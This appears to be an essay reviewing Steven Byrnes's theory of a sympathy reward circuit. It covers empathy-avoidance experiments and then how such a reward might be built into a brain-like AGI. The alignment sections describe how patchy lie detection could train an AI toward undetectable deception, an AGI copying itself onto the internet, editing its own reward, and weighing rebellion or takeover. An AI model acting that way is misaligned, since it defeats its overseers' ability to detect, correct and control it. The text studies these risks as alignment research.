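The second line of evidence is that people often avoid empathy when they can. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) reported 11 online studies with 1,204 participants in total. In the first two, participants chose between two decks of cards 40 times, and after each choice they saw a photograph of a child refugee. If they picked the empathy deck, they had to try to feel what the child was feeling and write a sentence about it. If they picked the other deck, they wrote a sentence about the child's age and gender. Nobody asked them to donate or help. Across all 11 studies, which varied the faces and the tasks, participants chose empathy about 36 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference.

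This looks like good news for Byrnes, but he needs people to avoid empathy because other people's suffering is unpleasant. Cameron and colleagues argue that they avoid it because it is mentally hard work, and several of their results support this:

- **Happy faces.** In one study, 50 participants saw each face before choosing a deck. They chose empathy for 37 percent of the sad faces and 38 percent of the happy ones. If they had only wanted to avoid pain, they should have been much more willing to share a happy person's feelings.
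- **Confidence.** In two studies, some participants heard that they were better at empathy than 95 percent of people. They chose it 48 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 22 and 33 percent among those who heard that they were average.
- **Time.** In another study, both decks required empathy, for either three seconds or ten. Participants chose the longer time only 38 percent of the time, but those who felt more upset by the pictures were no less likely to choose it.

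Byrnes can reasonably reply that his circuit scales sympathy by arousal, and that a photograph of a stranger probably causes very little. The reward might then be so weak that even a small effort outweighs it, whether the stranger is happy or sad. He also acknowledges that the pull of other people's happiness seems surprisingly weak in general. In theory, people should go out of their way to find happy beings whose joy they can share, yet few people want to watch a film whose characters are happy and successful from start to finish.

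Both motives may well operate. Cameron and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people avoided empathy because they expected it to distress them or cost them money. In one of their own supplementary studies, participants who read short descriptions of good and bad events, instead of looking at faces alone, preferred empathy to detachment and felt they were better at it. Cameron told Neuroscience News, in *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others*, that choices to feel compassion are also related to how hard it feels, and that compassion may come more easily toward family than toward strangers.

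A fairer test of Byrnes's claim would use participants' own friends. If he is right, people should seek out a happy friend's feelings and avoid a miserable friend's, whereas a theory based only on effort predicts little difference.

Later work has also raised doubts about the effort explanation. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* compared 20 people with amygdala damage, 20 with other brain damage and 24 healthy people. The two comparison groups rated empathy as more effortful than describing a face, but effort ratings did not significantly predict how often people chose empathy in any of the three groups. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* likewise found no significant link between people's choices and their ratings of effort, unpleasantness or success. These are weak challenges because the original correlation between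 effort and choice was only −0.23, and Cameron calculated that a study needs about 193 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20.

None of these experiments tests Byrnes's circuit. They measured choices, questionnaire answers and activity in the cortex and striatum, but not the signals he proposes in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Millidge's simpler theory could explain most of the same results.

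### Other side effects

People can also feel sympathy for things that don't warrant it. Byrnes gives two examples of such false positives: a silly one, working to improve the welfare of teddy bears, and a real one, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and tried to help it. Insects are a disputed case, on which Byrnes has no opinion. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he observes that someone who thinks of bees as automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. Anxiety can also lead people to sympathize with insects, since someone with a nagging worry that insects are suffering on a huge scale may come up with a story that justifies the worry, whether or not the story is true.

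Even when people sympathize with the right person, they may want to help in the wrong way. People tend to assume that others enjoy what they enjoy, so they may want a friend to be in a situation that they would like but the friend would not. Sympathy Reward also responds to how others feel, not to what they have asked for. It therefore gives people some motive to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to rescue someone from a struggle that he finds meaningful. Byrnes thinks it may have contributed to the use of lobotomies. Approval Reward usually outweighs these impulses, because people don't want their friends to resent them.

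Sympathy also makes people easy to manipulate. If Alice cares how Bob feels, Bob can influence her by looking miserable, so he has an incentive to feel miserable or pretend to.

Byrnes also uses Sympathy Reward to explain why people who get involved with a problem but don't completely solve it often attract blame, even if they made things better while their critics did nothing. A blogger named Jai jokingly called this the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics". Byrnes proposes that everyone learns to value friends who can't bear to see them suffer, and to be wary of people who can. If Alice is abroad while Bob suffers, people learn nothing about her from her failure to help. But if she deals with Bob in a calm, businesslike way and leaves him still suffering, people who care about Bob learn that his pain doesn't trouble her much, and they start to see her as an enemy.

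Byrnes adds that Alice would get credit if she gave everything she had and then sobbed on live television because it wasn't enough. If onlookers were just confusing involvement with responsibility, her tears shouldn't make much difference.

### Counterexamples and after-the-fact explanations

A reader of *Social drives 1* raised several cases that don't seem to fit the theory, including envy. When a friend wins an award, people sometimes feel displeasure, even though the friend is not an enemy and Sympathy Reward should make the news pleasant.

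Byrnes replied that he thinks envy is the frustration of being reminded of something desirable that one can't have, rather than a social instinct. A child who sees Sally drinking juice feels it, but so would a child who opened his lunch bag during a global juice shortage. The social part comes afterward, when the child starts to see Sally as the cause of the bad feeling, and therefore as something of an enemy.

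An experiment by Jie, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Interest Induces Counter-Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses*, fits this sequence fairly well. When volunteers only watched a game about dividing money, their reactions matched the players' emotions. Once the volunteers had a stake in the game, their reactions no longer matched. But this would also happen if people cared more about their own winnings than about another player's mood.

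The reader also asked about admiration for a rival, which Byrnes explains by the same rapid switching between friend and enemy that he proposes for Genghis Khan. Pity for a wounded enemy is harder to explain. The reader cited a survey in Afghanistan in which 63 percent of respondents said they would help a wounded enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 33 percent said they would not. Byrnes answered that there is probably no single explanation. He said that people have some control over which side of an enemy they attend to, and tend to choose the view that feels better overall. He added that some people take pride in their compassion and others in their viciousness, and that culture and circumstances also matter. All of this may be true, but it would explain the opposite survey result equally well.

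Byrnes also considered why compassion often fails to grow with the number of victims, and may even fade, while stage fright seems to get worse with a larger audience. He said that news of a distant earthquake is abstract and only loosely connected to the brain's innate detectors, whereas a speaker can look one real listener in the eye and then another. This explanation follows more naturally from his theory, because the innate detectors were already part of it.

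The reader found each answer reasonable but complained that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" to his model, and couldn't tell whether the answers came from one consistent theory. Byrnes acknowledged this danger. He thinks he is fairly good at telling a principled explanation from a convenient story, but admitted that everybody may think that about themselves. He described much of his reply as early, low-confidence brainstorming.

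Byrnes was less receptive to the reader's proposals for experiments. He doubted that anyone could know what the subjects were thinking, and he argued that an experiment is useful only when there are at least two plausible hypotheses to choose between. He said he usually has to work hard to find even one that fits neuroscience, evolution and everyday life. But this case does have rival hypotheses, including Millidge's theory of empathy and Cameron's explanation of why people avoid empathy, and they do not always predict the same thing.

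Byrnes suggested one measurement: checking whether a speaker's arousal jumps when they make eye contact with someone in the audience, and whether it jumps more in people with stage fright. He expected that it would, but said that if it didn't, he would be mildly surprised and probably wouldn't change his mind about anything important. Finding the jump therefore shouldn't do much to persuade anyone else.

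## Whether to build Sympathy Reward into a brain-like AGI

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, and Byrnes has spent much of 2026 considering whether they should include something like Sympathy Reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that a team that already has a powerful brain-like AGI asks him what code to write. The AGI lies and cheats whenever that brings more reward, and the team knows this but doesn't know how to fix it. Other groups will have similar systems within a year or two, or possibly within months.

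Byrnes's answer depends on four premises: designers influence an AGI's motives mainly through its reward function; at least one reward function can produce kindness, since some humans turn out kind; researchers can work out how the human reward function does this and adapt it; and its good effects will carry over to a machine.

### The four premises

The reward function trains what the agent wants, but it doesn't control the agent completely. A brain-like AGI would judge a new plan by its learned value function, before any reward arrived. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of addictive drugs, which the human reward function would favor taking but many people refuse because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics in effect edit their own reward function by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. An AGI could do the same to a reward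 that its programmers cared about. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes points out that if part of the reward function hasn't fired yet, the AGI has learned no desires from it and may see no reason to keep it. The programmers would therefore have to plan the AGI's early experiences too.

Developers could also try to plant desires directly. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes this as his other general plan. Developers would make the AGI want to obey people, follow the law or invent a better solar cell, and hope it still wanted this after learning much more. His main doubt is whether the desire would keep its meaning as the AGI acquired new ideas and technologies. He is also uneasy about giving an agent a motivation system unlike any that has existed. He has come to see the two plans as points on a spectrum and dislikes the whole spectrum, but by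 July 2026 he was much more pessimistic about planting desires.

Human-like rewards at least have a precedent in humans. Byrnes argues that if some people can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if no people can, humanity is lost whatever it builds. This is a good argument that a solution exists, but it gives little assurance about any particular AGI. Most people never get the chance to run the world, and one reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) observed that even people who aren't sociopaths are often ruthless once they hold a lot of power.

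Programmers also can't tell from the existence of kind people what reward function to write. Evolution found the human one by trying variations over a vast number of lifetimes, whereas an AI company can't afford millions of full-scale training runs. The company could search automatically for the best values of a few settings, but Byrnes expects every AI in the range that anyone can now specify to be ruthless. Programmers would first have to understand the mechanism that makes people kind, and his compassion / spite circuit is still a hypothesis. A reward function based on that circuit might work even if the brain does something else, but then the existence of kind people would no longer be evidence that it works.

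Byrnes worries most about the last premise. Human social instincts might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and never becomes much more powerful than everyone else. He doubts that an AGI could live under those conditions permanently.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in AI research is behaviorist. One exception is a curiosity reward, which an agent gets for encountering something it did not predict.

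If overseers punish an AI for lying, they can punish only the lies they detect. At first, "lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad" fit the AI's experience equally well, but each successful undetected lie is evidence for the second. To use invented numbers, suppose a successful lie brings a reward of +1 and a detected one −10. If the overseers catch 30 percent of lies, the average reward for a lie is −2.3, and the AI learns to avoid lying. If it learns to tell lies that they catch only 1 percent of the time, the average is +0.89. The training then rewards careful deception, and Byrnes expects the habit to spread to much larger schemes, such as the AI secretly copying itself onto the internet.

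Sympathy Reward depends on what the agent believes about someone's feelings, so it can work even when no detector picks up the harm. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being, Omega, who offers him a button that would vaporize a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would find out. He attributes the difference between himself and the scheming AI partly to a reward function that responds to the belief that the aliens are happy. Implementing this in software would require some way to read the agent's thoughts as it thinks them.

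This removes the incentive to hide the harm from others but leaves an incentive to hide it from oneself. People's habit of looking away from suffering shows how strong that incentive can be. An AGI with the same kind of reward could benefit from believing that the aliens were fine or could not really feel anything.

### From sympathy to pride

Byrnes concludes that Sympathy Reward alone would produce a disaster, even if it worked as intended. It makes an agent want a particular outcome, in which people feel more pleasure and less displeasure. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might satisfy that desire by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. It might instead kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. People feel a weaker form of this desire when they want to impose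 happiness on a friend, but they rarely have the power to act on it to the same extent.

To restrain this, Byrnes wants the AGI to care about how it acts as well as how things turn out. In an earlier post, he suggested a simple version in which an AI that wants to make paperclips scores each plan on whether there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control, then combines the scores. The second test has to cover the whole plan, because an AI that cared only that humans ended up in control could seize power now and give it back later.

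Byrnes thinks this kind of restraint in people comes largely from Approval Reward. An admired friend's approval is rewarding, and imagining it is faintly rewarding too. He guesses that many people consider how they look from the outside 10,000 times a day, and he calls the result pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when wearing them alone, and someone whose friends value honesty can feel proud of telling the truth when nobody could check. People even care how they would look to a cartoon character. They can't brainwash the character into approving of them, so the desire must be about the kind of person they are.

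Byrnes therefore wants the AGI to have both rewards, although he finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and the effects of the two combined harder still.

### Who counts, who has power, and which motive wins

One worry is that the AGI would have the wrong "moral circle", the set of beings whose feelings matter to it. It might regard people as most people regard bacteria, or spend resources that people needed on teddy bears. Innate detectors for faces and voices wouldn't fully determine the circle, since learning and culture also affect who gets sympathy. Byrnes speculates, for example, that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until around 1300–800 BC, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues. A reader added that sympathy might fade with distance, so that an AGI could care about everyone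 to some extent but so little about foreigners that it became, in effect, a national security maximizer.

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether virtue depends on a balance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that were practically impossible to catch, so perhaps nothing would deter it. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

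On reflection, Byrnes thinks his own honesty comes from pride in being honest and correct rather than from fear of being caught. As evidence, he says that he worries about being caught in lies that wouldn't bother the other person, yet hardly minds annoying people in public when he is sure he is right. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee still lived among people who could judge and oppose him, and Byrnes notes that people's behavior can deteriorate without social contact. He concludes that some virtuous motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in an agent with the right setup.

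The remaining worry is that the desire for pleasant outcomes would gradually override the virtues. An AGI that wanted hedonium and also wanted to respect social norms might slowly shift the norms until people accepted hedonium. Byrnes replies that an AGI capable of such a plan should also notice what it was doing, and could object to it. He adds that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm every other motive and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without dominating. He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive. It also doesn't establish what the right strength is, or whether it would stay right as the AGI learned.

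### Turning the circuit into software

The easiest change to the human design would be to make the friend/enemy parameter always positive. The AGI would then never enjoy anyone's suffering or want to pick a fight. Byrnes doesn't think it would need spite to deal with bullies, since it could stop them out of sympathy for their victims.

However, an AGI that had never felt spite might misread a spiteful person, because in the human circuit, people recognize a feeling in someone else by using a concept they learned from their own feelings. Byrnes suggests giving the AGI a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or finding another way to teach it what the feeling is. One reader doubted that the friendly and hostile halves could be separated, and expected a more capable system to resist the attempt.

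The second option raises the more general problem of how the reward function could identify the AGI's concepts of human feelings. Programmers could copy the brain and give the AGI emotions of its own, or they could let it watch a lot of video, then search inside it for the concepts it had formed and label them. Byrnes leans toward labeling, though either approach would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.

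The programmers must also decide when to stop labeling. If they keep correcting the AGI with new labels, it will eventually reach situations where the labels don't match what the programmers meant, and it will learn to exploit the difference. If they stop, the AGI's ideas will keep changing until the old labels lose their meaning. Byrnes tentatively prefers to keep updating, as people do.

The AGI would not have grown up with a human body or a human family, so ordinary machine-learning classifiers would replace the brainstem's detectors of faces, speech and so on. Byrnes would tune them to people but not animals, reasoning that most people want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice from them. Animals would then depend on human goodwill. He would also reward the AGI for paying attention to people. Watching videos could then train Sympathy Reward, while Approval Reward would require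 live conversation, in which someone might say "great!" when the AGI solved a problem. The programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counted.

Byrnes's own warning in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* is a serious objection to this use of classifiers. He argues that a powerful agent trained to maximize a classifier's output will find bizarre inputs that score higher than anything the designers had in mind. A face detector that works well on ordinary video might respond even more strongly to something that isn't a face. It may help that the circuit uses its detectors to decide when to read feelings, rather than simply rewarding the agent for seeing faces. But the agent would still find it rewarding to pay attention to people, and the predictors that recognize feelings are also learned models, which may have the same weakness.

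Byrnes reports no simulation of an agent with Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward. A small simulation could show whether the parts work together, and perhaps whether the agent learns to look away from suffering. It would be much less informative about how an agent would behave if it could overpower everyone around it.

### A truth-seeking, disagreeable nerd

Byrnes's favorite version of the plan is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" with read-only access to books and websites. Rather than run the world, it would try to work out how humanity could survive the arrival of superintelligence and discuss the options with people. It would have to tell them things they did not want to hear.

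Byrnes sees two ways for such an agent to become proud of its honesty. Similarly, a person might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then feels proud of resembling them. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AGI because an AGI that wanted someone's approval would learn whatever won it, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers to give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which social rewards might then turn into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks he became scrupulous about honesty this way himself.

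Byrnes admits that he may like the idea because it is familiar, and that the mechanism looks absurdly convoluted. An important step relies on "cross-talk" between thoughts, which he can't yet explain. One reader questioned whether pride in being right is independent of approval, since a person who defends an unpopular view may expect others to eventually agree.

Even if the AGI were honest, people might not believe it. Byrnes thinks protecting the world from a dangerous superintelligence will require something drastic and unpalatable, so he expects strong pressure to ignore the AGI's advice. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but his other ideas seem worse. An AGI that acted on its own conclusions could move faster, but any flaw in its values might shape the whole future. An AGI that just wanted to be helpful would probably flatter people.

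Another reader proposed making AIs averse to risk, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes answered with an example in which a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and, if nothing works, a rival superintelligence will destroy everyone, including the AI. Honest advice is then a worse bet for the AI than rebellion unless it has more than a 50 percent chance of saving the world. The AI may also prefer to collect its payment for advice that sounds good but won't work. The reader agreed that this was a flaw, but argued that the odds would improve if people let trusted AIs carry out their own plans. Byrnes replied that an AI with that much freedom would have no need to rebel.

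### If AGI comes from language models

All of this assumes that AGI will be brain-like. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes estimated that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect large language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He works on brain-like AGI instead, arguing that nobody knows which kind of AI will reach superintelligence and that few people are preparing for the brain-like kind. His stronger reason is that he expects language models to stop short of AGI.

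Byrnes argues that LLMs get most of their abilities, and much of their niceness, by imitating human writing. Companies then apply reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), he calculates that even if this second stage used half the computing power, it might supply only about 0.01 percent of the information the model learns. He grants that the stage is very useful, since raising a model's success rate on a task from 0.1 percent to 90 percent makes an enormous practical difference, but he argues that most of the information needed to find the answer already came from imitation.

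He thinks imitation can't provide the ability to keep building new knowledge, as humanity did when it went from the Stone Age to modern science without a teacher. In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he proposes training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. Nobody has run this experiment, but he predicts that the model couldn't extend the subject, because each idea depends on several others and the model has only a limited number of processing steps to understand them before it produces the next word. He doesn't expect the model's notes to help, since it would have to make sense of them with the same unchanged network.

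A reader replied that notes do help, because a model can write down an insight that took many steps to reach and start from it when producing later words. The reader added that reinforcement learning can train the model to write notes it can use later, and doubted that automating AI research would require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Another objection was that a change as small as 0.01 percent could matter a great deal, because goals and reasoning habits may take up very little information compared with facts about the world. Byrnes called that reader's overall view very reasonable.

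Language-model systems have meanwhile gone well beyond routine work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Byrnes responded that the models had not built a new field, because mathematicians could understand such results quickly using ideas they already had.

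None of these results directly refutes his claim about open-ended learning over long periods. But he has admitted he finds it hard to turn the claim into predictions about what future models will fail to do, so it is a weak basis for ruling those models out. Even if a new approach is needed, it won't necessarily take long to arrive, as Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026).

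If language models do become AGI, the value of Byrnes's proposal will depend on how they keep learning. He thinks any system that learns far beyond human knowledge needs an objective for choosing which new ideas to keep, and that pursuing this objective will gradually dilute the niceness it got from imitation. Programmers would then face the same question about rewards. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought it more likely than not that developers could prevent the dilution by continuing to train a model's character as it learns, so that it interprets new experiences through values it already has. In that case, the model would have learned compassion from human writing, and developers would not need to copy the hypothalamus.

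The two approaches could also be combined. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (a group of brain structures that includes the striatum), suspected that the main thing language models lack is an equivalent of the regions beneath the cortex. If so, AGI might be a language model with some extra parts, possibly including something like Sympathy Reward.
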